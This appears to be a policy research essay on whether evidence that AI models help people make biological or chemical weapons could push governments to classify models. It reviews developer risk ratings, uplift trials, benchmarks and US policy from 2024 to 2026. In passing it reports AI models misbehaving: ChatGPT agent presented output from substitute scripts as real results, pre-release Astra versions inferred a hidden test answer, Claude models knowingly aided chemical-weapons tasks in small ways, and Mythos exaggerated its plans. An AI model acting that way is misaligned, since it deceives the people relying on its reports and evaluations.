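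Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expected secrecy but opposed it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, also from April 2025, he argued that secrecy would make people more likely to lose control of AI and would concentrate power. His argument gave safety advocates a reason to resist the outcome that Aschenbrenner thought inevitable.

### Andreessen's account of meetings in 2024

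The most direct claim that officials had considered classification came from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups. In a December 2024 interview with Bari Weiss of The Free Press, he said that at meetings earlier that year he had told Biden administration officials they could not restrict mathematics that was already public. By his account, they replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and removed them from the research community, and would do the same to the mathematics underlying AI if necessary.

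Andreessen told a similar story on Joe Rogan's podcast. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him saying that officials expected to control "two or three companies" and advised against founding start-ups. He said the meeting made him endorse Donald Trump. Neither remark, as quoted, concerns biological or chemical weapons.

Some other people have commented, but none of them has confirmed the remark about physics from direct knowledge:

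- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would probably have run one of the favored companies. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration* reports that he denied hearing of a plan to allow only a few AI companies. His denial does not address classification.
- David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, called Andreessen's account "True" in 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Nothing in his post indicates that he attended the meetings.
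- Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, joined him on a July 2024 podcast on which they named White House officials they had met. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes them naming Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The passage does not link either official to the remark about physics.

The account therefore rests on the recollection of one participant, who was explaining a political choice and had money at stake. He had also made the nuclear comparison himself in March 2024, when he likened AGI to the race for the atomic bomb, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*. He may have reported the officials accurately, or he may have heard a loose historical analogy as a threat.

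Even if the account is accurate, it shows only that some officials thought classification was possible. They would probably have needed a new law to classify mathematics that private researchers produce for themselves.

### The October 2024 memorandum

The Biden administration's written plans were more modest. The National Security Memorandum on AI, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, ordered work on classified tests of models but did not order anyone to classify the models themselves.

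The memorandum required a roadmap within 210 days, by 22 May 2025, for classified tests of whether advanced models could create or worsen deliberate chemical and biological threats. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in 2025, had to consult the Pentagon, write the roadmap and send it to the national security adviser. The roadmap had to cover which tests mattered most, how to protect sensitive information, and how to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons development.

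The Energy Department also had 270 days, until 21 July 2025, to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run such tests. Homeland Security would supply information about threats, help interpret the results and advise other agencies on reducing the risks.

Testing was less developed in biology and chemistry than in the other fields. The memorandum gave agencies only 120 days to develop the ability to test models for cyber and nuclear risks, and the nuclear testers had already been examining Claude for six months. In biology and chemistry, the agencies first had to work out what a classified test should look like.

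Under the memorandum, if an agency found through testing that a model's capabilities could seriously harm public safety, the AI Safety Institute would inform the developer and pass on any recommendations for reducing the risk. This warning was the standard response, but the memorandum did not prevent officials from going further under other powers.

President Trump took office three months later and revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but his administration remained interested in testing. Hopkins notes in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that the administration's July 2025 plan directed CAISI to lead evaluations of national security risks with developers, much as the memorandum had. She describes the CAISI-led evaluations as unclassified.

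It is unclear whether the agencies completed the classified roadmap and the pilot project. They do not appear to have published either, but they might have kept both confidential even if they had finished on time. The roadmap happened to be due on the day that Anthropic activated ASL-3, which was the first time a developer said that it could not rule out serious uplift. The roadmap was the government's plan for secretly checking such claims.

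### From uplift to classification, step by step

None of these writers set out a complete argument that proof of uplift would lead to classification. Combining their claims gives something like this:

1. A credible test shows that a model gives people serious uplift in making biological or chemical weapons.
2. National security officials learn of the result and believe it.
3. They conclude that the developer's safeguards and security will not contain the danger.
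4. They decide that keeping the weights, test results or research secret would reduce the danger.
5. They prefer classification to licensing, export controls or managed access.
6. They obtain the power to classify private work, either from Congress or through a contract that the developer accepts.
7. They put the secrecy into practice before somebody else releases an equally capable model.

A long chain of events can be unlikely even if each step looks likely. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all seven is 0.8^7, or about 21%. These numbers are only an illustration. The chance that a government classifies a model for any reason could be higher, because theft or hacking could lead to classification without step 1.

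*AI 2027* departs from the argument at step 3. Its officials accept an alarming test result but trust the safeguards on the company's servers. Those safeguards would not protect a model with published weights, but publication would also undermine step 4, because the weights could no longer be made secret. The case for secrecy based on uplift is therefore strongest when testers find the uplift before release and the developer's security looks poor.

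Step 5 has the least support. Aschenbrenner rejects ordinary regulation because he thinks it would be too slow for an explosion in AI capabilities, in which the situation might change every week. That reasoning does not easily apply to a model that gives novices better laboratory advice. Officials could require stronger filters or checks on who uses such a model, and the developer could still sell it.

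Step 7 would also be expensive. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five levels of security that researchers at RAND, a think tank, proposed for AI models. The highest is meant to withstand spy agencies with a thousand or more staff on a single operation. A project would need guarded buildings, computers with no outside connection and checks on every hardware supplier to reach that level. Background checks can take months or years. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and many of those researchers might not get clearances.

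Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND proposal, told AI Frontiers that only small groups working directly with the weights would need to follow the strictest rules. That makes secrecy more practical for a company's research staff, but selling access to the model could still expose sensitive information. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract such information, including the weights. Outsiders can also collect a model's answers and use them to train a smaller model to imitate it. A government that classified a model's weights might therefore have to restrict public access to the model as well.

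## The designations since May 2025 and the evidence behind them

Anthropic's ASL-3 decision of 22 May 2025 was the first of a series. OpenAI and Google reported worrying results for their own models that summer, and by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI routinely gave their strongest models extra safeguards against biological misuse. Most of these decisions rested on weaker evidence than the argument for classification assumes, because the developers chose to act before they had a credible test showing serious uplift.

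### The decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a lower threshold for help to novices and a higher one for help to experts. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices "meaningful assistance" in creating known severe threats. It rates a model Critical if the model could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous kind of threat, or could carry out all the engineering work by itself.

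By June 2026 Anthropic was using two similar thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new kinds of weapon. In practice, Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

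On 19 June 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's executives expected new models to reach the High threshold soon. On 17 July the company released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user, and gave it OpenAI's first High rating. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of improvements could take a model across it even if each one looked minor.

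OpenAI also rated GPT-5 High as a precaution in August 2025, and kept GPT-5.6 at High in 2026. Google reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google sets that level below the capability it fears so that it has time to prepare. xAI's 2025 risk policy relies more on limiting how often a model answers restricted questions. That measures how well the safeguards work, so a model could pass even if it would be very dangerous without them.

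| Date | Model | Biological and chemical rating | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Anthropic could not rule out uplift to people with basic training |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | OpenAI had no definitive evidence and acted as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning level reached | Google treated this as an alert, short of the dangerous level itself |
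| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High | OpenAI again acted as a precaution |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 | High | OpenAI kept the rating |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Anthropic found the CB-2 decision much less clear than before |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Anthropic did not consider it more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Anthropic saw modest gains and the same main weaknesses |
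| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High, below Critical | OpenAI acted as a precaution after three of four tests passed its marks |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 | Anthropic kept strong biology safeguards on Fable |

GPT-6 Astra was also OpenAI's first model to reach Critical, but only for its cyber capabilities.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which covers the November release, anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for managed access to Mythos, which Anthropic runs itself.

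### From "cannot rule out" to "can likely"

The developers are hardly more certain than they were in 2025 about how much their models could help novices. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passes the CB-1 threshold, and treats it as if it does. It concludes only that Mythos 5.1's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. OpenAI still calls Astra's rating precautionary and says further laboratory studies may change it.

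In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could likely speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. This went further than its 2025 position, which was only that it could not exclude uplift. The new position was still a judgment based on expert reviews and exercises, since nobody had compared weapons teams that used the model with similar teams that did not.

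Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2 partly because of how Anthropic defines that threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among its recent policy changes. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new threshold depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. He considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. A model that makes an expert team faster and more likely to succeed, without replacing any of its members, would stay below the threshold. A government worried about such a team might well set a lower threshold.

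Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 that restrict frontier biology research and hand such requests to a weaker Claude model. But it thought that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe such states were prioritizing this, and it rated the overall risk from new weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model. Officials arguing for secret weights would find more support in this assessment than in any of the novice ratings, because even stronger filters offer no protection once somebody has stolen the model.

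A high-risk designation can also reduce a developer's incentive to find out whether the danger is real. Anthropic says that if the required safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a product, but it means that even a long series of designations may never produce the proof the forecasters had in mind.

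### Trials of weapons planning

The trial behind the ASL-3 decision, described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), gave participants up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The others also had Claude, with its safeguards removed to measure the model's full capabilities. Biodefense experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

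Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about 63% on average and the control group about 25%, which gives the 2.53 ratio mentioned earlier. Their plans also had substantially fewer critical failures, mistakes that would wreck the whole attempt. Because the control group used the internet, the trial measured uplift in the strict sense. However, each group had only about ten people.

Earlier models had not produced this effect. A RAND experiment with a similar design, conducted in 2023 and published in 2024, found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a language model. Anthropic attributes the change to better models. The RAND result fairly describes the models of its time but has little bearing on those of 2026.

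For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested teams with more expertise. It asked five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a person skilled at using language models, to construct catastrophic scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most steps, and the least for acquiring and producing the agent. All five plans had critical gaps. The model also tended to suggest complicated designs instead of simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it recovered poorly when someone pointed out its errors.

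A separate exercise with a beneficial goal gave what Anthropic considered its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be close to CB-2. Six biologists, each paired with a language model expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that teams without AI would have needed an average of 72.5 working days to do the same work.

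The 72.5 days is an estimate, because no team worked without AI. With three teams on each side, one very good or very bad team can also change the result. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. Together, the two exercises suggest that the model closes much of the gap between a generalist and a specialist in writing a plan, but they cannot show whether either group's plan would work.

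The exercise for Mythos 5.2 used different tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 for those written with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach CB-2 but complains that Anthropic did not make clear what higher number would have triggered it. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 decision, noted how much the assessment depended on tests that need many hours of human work.

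### Trials in the laboratory

Planning trials don't test hands-on work, and few studies have measured it. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people did basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no evidence of uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might matter less than many people believe. The pilot was too small and the procedures too simple to settle that question. Anthropic agreed to co-sponsor a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

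In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

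This is the best available evidence against large uplift for novices, but it is easy to overinterpret. Only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial would probably have missed even a true doubling of the completion rate. The pooled estimate is also consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a more than twofold improvement. The participants used models from mid-2025, which were far weaker than Astra or Mythos 5.2.

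The trial counts against the optimistic reading of Anthropic's pilot. On harder tasks, about 94% of novices failed whether or not they had help, so hands-on skill seems to be an obstacle, as in the earlier two-step example.

Expert reviewers of ChatGPT agent had expected something similar. OpenAI asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that would not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields because these people already had laboratory experience and judgment, which beginners would still need. The model also made errors that could set back a moderately experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

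### Tests made of questions

Developers rely heavily on question tests because they are cheap and quick to repeat. OpenAI bases its High rating largely on four of them. In each case it set a mark from the performance of human experts and compared Astra with it:

| What the test covers | Questions | OpenAI's mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
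| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that people gain from hands-on work | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because its models have learned to decline dangerous questions, and a model that refuses could still know the answer. On the third test, this raises Astra's score from 38 questions to 54, which takes it above the mark. The adjustment is generous, but Astra would also be above the mark if OpenAI left out the 16 refused questions, with 38 right out of 44, or about 86%.

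The second test is the exception. In 2025 OpenAI reported that all its models scored below the median expert's 42% on it, and Astra's unadjusted score is still slightly below that. If models were generally becoming better laboratory advisers, scores on this test should have risen too.

Scores on the virology test are harder to dismiss, because experts do poorly on it. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic points out that they were answering questions within their own specialties. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, measured 57.8% for Astra, the highest score it had seen, and Anthropic measured 58% for Mythos 5.1.

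Yet beating experts on such a test has not separated dangerous models from safe ones. OpenAI found in 2025 that even GPT-4o, an older model it had not rated High, beat the average human score of 40% on a version of the virology test. OpenAI now thinks models may have reached the ceiling on two of its four tests for High and is considering retiring those two tests. A test that no longer distinguishes between models can still justify keeping a safeguard, but it provides little evidence of whether the risk has grown.

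SecureBio's other results for Astra were mixed. Astra scored 65.9% on questions about working with human pathogens, about the same as GPT-5.6's 66.5%. On a set of very hard biology questions, the score fell from 67.6% to 61.6%. These figures leave out questions the model refused, which makes them difficult to compare with OpenAI's own.

### Using design tools and creating new viruses

Models have made clearer progress as agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own. In July 2025 SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a protein design program. According to OpenAI, the model could not install or run the program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results. In September 2026 Astra became the first model in SecureBio's tests to produce usable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power. SecureBio also had agents rebuild specialized biological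 AI models from published papers. According to OpenAI, the models Astra rebuilt reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6.

Specialized tools of this kind can already design working viruses. King and colleagues used AI models trained on genetic sequences to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, in a study released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Science* in August 2026. They made and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced viable viruses. The researchers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the main training data. Their results could help treat bacterial infections that resist antibiotics.

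The study shows that AI can design a whole functioning virus that does not exist in nature. It is not evidence of uplift, because experts did the work in a well-equipped laboratory and the study did not compare them with experts who lacked the tool. The researchers started from a very small and thoroughly studied virus, and about 95% of the designs failed. Nobody has published a similar success with a virus that infects people, which would be much more alarming.

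OpenAI's tests for Critical look for early signs that a general-purpose model could do comparable design work. The model has to predict the results of unpublished experiments, such as how changes to a human protein affect its function or how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. In the evolution test, the model could use several specialized tools, including some from the Evo family that King and colleagues used. OpenAI reports that Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four current tests. It came closest in predicting whether modified viral shells used in gene therapy would assemble correctly, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6's score was almost the same.

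OpenAI calls these marks preliminary, and it set three of them partly through a survey of 14 outside experts. It also found a flaw in an older test that was supposed to hide from the model how many of the five proposed proteins would bind to their target. Some unfinished versions of Astra worked out the number from the name of a computer setting. The final Astra scored 0% on that test and GPT-5.6 scored 7.6%, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's gains elsewhere. OpenAI has retired the test.

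Anthropic's models did better in a related test, in which they had to analyze measurements of RNA sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people from the top of the US job market for this work. Anthropic still kept the model below CB-2 because it rarely produced new ideas, exaggerated what its plans could achieve and sometimes misreported published findings. Anthropic regards such timed tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk.

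### The dispute over physical obstacles

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made the best-known criticism of this evidence in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025). It argued that question tests and written plans leave out much of what makes a weapon difficult to build. An attacker must obtain materials and equipment, perform delicate work repeatedly, produce enough of the agent and avoid detection, and a model can get a perfect score on a test without making any of this much easier.

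Replying in its September 2025 essay, Anthropic conceded that written trials are "imperfect proxies" but argued that physical obstacles have been shrinking for other reasons. Genetic material has become cheaper to make, and standard kits and equipment are easy to buy. If materials hold attackers back less than they used to, the knowledge a model supplies matters more. The company also argued that a model, unlike a website, can help a person who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure.

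Brent and McKelvey's objection to the idea of tacit knowledge, described earlier, supports the same side. OpenAI has tried to address the criticism by writing better questions. For one test, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then introduced realistic mistakes for the model to find. The model can't copy the answers from a publication, but it still receives a neat written description of what went wrong. A novice in a laboratory may not notice the important detail, or know that it is worth mentioning.

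The randomized trial mostly supports Epoch AI's position, since novices with good advice still failed in the lab. Anthropic's argument is stronger for trained people, who already have the hands-on skills and lack only expertise from another specialty. Its safeguards increasingly address this group too. The 2025 filters focused on weapons information that might help people with basic training, while the filters on Fable 5 also restrict advanced research that only a biologist would attempt.

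### Chemical weapons

The high-risk designations cover biology and chemistry together, but most of the evidence is about biology. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and uses them as indicators for the whole category. None of the tests in its table concerns chemical weapons, so a government can learn almost nothing from a High rating about what OpenAI's model can do in chemistry.

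Anthropic tested chemistry separately for Mythos 5, though without automated tests. Seven chemists with PhDs used the model to work on a new chemical agent, and three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, though participants mostly rated the uplift as moderate. The comparison group had only three people, so one unusually able or unlucky chemist could have changed the result considerably.

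Expert reviewers of the same model rated its chemical help at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the median rating for biology. They also found that it made arithmetic errors, invented quantities that looked as reliable as real ones, and could not write or check molecular notation correctly. Its instructions for larger quantities were too general for anyone but a trained chemist. Its attack plans seemed plausible but had problems of physics and scale that the model could not solve.

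Anthropic reports that, on a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 the rating for advice comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. An average would hide this disagreement. The reviewers may have asked very different questions or differed in how well they could get useful answers from the model.

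Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had found cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while operating a computer in tests, knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways". This shows that the models did not always refuse, but not that their help was useful, so it is evidence about safeguards rather than uplift. The DualChem test mentioned earlier does not measure uplift either, since it tests what models know and not whether that knowledge helps anyone. Chemistry has had no equivalent of the laboratory trial with 153 people.

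### Whether the forecasts' condition has been met

Controlled trials have shown serious uplift in planning a biological or chemical weapon, but nothing published by early December 2026 demonstrates serious uplift in making one. The only large controlled trial of laboratory work found no significant effect, and it tested models that are now more than a year old.

Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 comes closest. The company concluded that the model would likely provide material help, despite having a commercial reason to play such a finding down. But the conclusion rests on judgment, and it concerns well-resourced expert teams, whereas Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* described help to novices and amateurs. SecureBio, the outside evaluator with the most published results, found possible help for attackers in both ChatGPT agent and Astra, but was uncertain how useful Astra's most worrying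 answer would be in practice.

The forecasters never said how much uplift would be enough. A cautious official could decide that the planning trials and Anthropic's judgment already justify secrecy, especially for a model whose weights a foreign state might steal. Proof that a model had helped people complete the dangerous work would require another laboratory trial, with current models and enough participants to detect a doubling in success.

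## How governments responded to the first designations, May 2025 to May 2026

The first high-risk designations led to briefings and closer work between OpenAI and officials, but no government publicly responded with a secrecy order. Most other government action on AI and biology over the following year had begun before Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. The largest shift in US policy came after a model proved unusually good at hacking.

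### OpenAI's warning and its meeting with officials

OpenAI warned governments before it made its first designation. On 18 June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, the company wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its coming models to reach the High threshold, and it announced a biodefense summit for July. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026, reports that OpenAI briefed the Trump administration and, in July 2025, hosted more than 50 government experts at its San Francisco headquarters.

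The meeting was mainly about how governments could use AI to defend against biological threats. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, writes in *Risky Business* that the meeting also included some discussion of how to reduce misuse. OpenAI had also invited nongovernmental organizations, and it hoped to deepen its partnerships with the US and allied governments. The officials were therefore potential users of OpenAI's models as well as potential regulators.

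These contacts are more clearly linked to a designation, or at least to an expected one, than anything else governments did in this period. But OpenAI initiated them in 2025, whereas officials had sought out Collaborations Pharmaceuticals after the 2022 paper on chemical weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July, and neither the company nor the White House has publicly described any request to hold back the model or its test results.

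By May 2026 some government laboratories were using OpenAI's biology models. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offered selected US and allied government bodies access to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model restricted to vetted users. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was studying how the company's tools could help its scientists design treatments and vaccines, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use the model to screen altered enzymes. OpenAI decided which officials qualified for this managed access. Classification would give the government the decision about who qualified, including among OpenAI's own employees.

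Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that President Trump had postponed an executive order on reviewing powerful models about a week earlier, hours before he was due to sign it. With no government process in place, OpenAI set its own terms, though it told Buntz that it had briefed the White House and several agencies on its plans.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July 2025, two months after the ASL-3 designation. The plan addresses biosecurity and the testing of frontier models for national security risks in separate passages. It put CAISI in charge of the tests, working with developers and with agencies that have expertise in biology. It also called for CAISI to build and update tests with the national security agencies, and for those agencies to recruit leading AI researchers.

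The biosecurity passage is mostly about synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a company that screens orders can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence, whatever advice the customer got from an AI model. The plan called for requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also called for enforcement, because institutions had previously been able to just attest that they complied. It directed the White House science office to help suppliers share data about suspicious customers. Hopkins explains that a buyer might otherwise split an order among several companies, none of which would see the whole sequence.

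The contents of the plan originated before Anthropic's designation, although the plan's timing makes it look like a response. Hopkins traces the funding requirement to an executive order of 5 May 2025, and then to President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which published her guide, had recommended several of the provisions. The designations may still have made it easier to keep biology in the plan.

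Hopkins wanted CAISI to concentrate on risks that could cause a pandemic. She thought it could not sustain the dozens of expensive tests that developers were running, and that trying might draw attention to lesser dangers. She also argued that CAISI should test a few specialized biology models, such as Evo 2, because their training data might give them more worrying abilities than much larger general-purpose models have. She recommended managed access for the most dangerous biological data. Both the plan and her commentary focus on testing and controlling supplies, and neither proposes classifying models.

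### The overdue DNA screening policy

When the first designation came, the United States had a nucleic acid synthesis screening policy but was about to lose it. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page by the health department's preparedness agency, ASPR, the White House science office released the policy on 29 April 2024. It made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the requirements were set to take effect on 26 April 2025 and put no obligation on suppliers or on customers without federal research money.

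On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, by 3 August. The order came 17 days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so it cannot have been a response to the activation. The deadline passed with no new policy. In the summer of 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked the science office for an explanation, noting that it had been more than 400 days since the order. The replacement had still not appeared in August.

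Screening matters more if the skeptics about AI uplift are right about physical obstacles, because suppliers that check their orders make materials harder to get. Both sides of that dispute could support the policy, and OpenAI called for stronger screening in its June 2025 warning. The policy required no new law, secret information or finding about any particular model. It was still not finished on time, despite two designations within eleven weeks of the President's order.

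### Biosecurity staff at the White House

The White House also had few people left who could assess a developer's warning. As many as 30 people there worked on biosecurity by the end of President Biden's term, according to three unnamed former officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned in January 2025, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and removed all the staff of the White House pandemic office. It revived the pandemic office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa.

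The former officials described a small, changing group of replacements that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees with little experience in the field, and an Air Force doctor. The fellow could not lawfully have read a classified test result. Ordinary classification also requires officials to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and they would struggle to do so without specialists to consult.

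These cuts began before the designations and had other causes, but they limited what the White House could do once the warnings came. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments also fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, after peaking in 2024, and that more cuts had been proposed. According to Buntz, the 2027 budget request would cut $356 million from the preparedness agency but spare its work on drugs and vaccines.

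A White House official replied that the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". The official wrote that the White House "has been developing policy for over a year" and that the AI Action Plan was part of that work. The official called the Biden-era screening policy inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people who had worked on it, but did not address questions about staffing. The reply is fair about the Action Plan but less persuasive on screening, because the administration had suspended an imperfect policy and not replaced it for over a year.

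### CAISI's voluntary tests

CAISI was testing models for biological and chemical risks before any developer made a designation. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025), OpenAI said that CAISI had been evaluating its models' chemical, biological and cyber capabilities for more than a year.

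CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT agent, the first model that OpenAI rated High for biology, and OpenAI gave CAISI biological questions to use in trying to get past the safeguards. But the detailed results that OpenAI published from CAISI's work that summer were about computer security. CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a statement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, mentions cyber attackers but not biology. The public did not learn what CAISI thought of the model's biological abilities.

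On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements would let CAISI evaluate the developers' models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part and give their views through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

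According to the announcement, the agreements "support testing in classified environments". This means that classified tests were allowed, but not that any took place, and the announcement does not mention biology or chemistry. OpenAI confirmed that CAISI ran biological and chemical tests but did not say where. There is therefore no public confirmation that any biological or chemical test ran in a classified setting, although the nuclear tests of Claude did.

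### The withdrawn announcement

CAISI took the announcement off its website three days later. According to the Washington Post, as cited in Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026), it did so because the White House was sensitive about the announcement. Reuters reported that by the following Monday the page showed an error message, and that it later redirected to CAISI's main page (ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said CAISI had been told to remove the page while the White House worked out its executive order on AI. The removal did little to hide the agreements because NIST had also sent out the text by e-mail.

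Commerce Department officials and national security aides disagreed over which part of the government should test models, in what the Post's sources called a "knife fight". The national cyber director had proposed a new testing center under the Director of National Intelligence. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should be involved but should not run all the testing, partly because biological and chemical weapons are not the NSA's specialty. If testing had moved to those agencies, the results would probably have become more secret, and the people handling them would have known less about biology.

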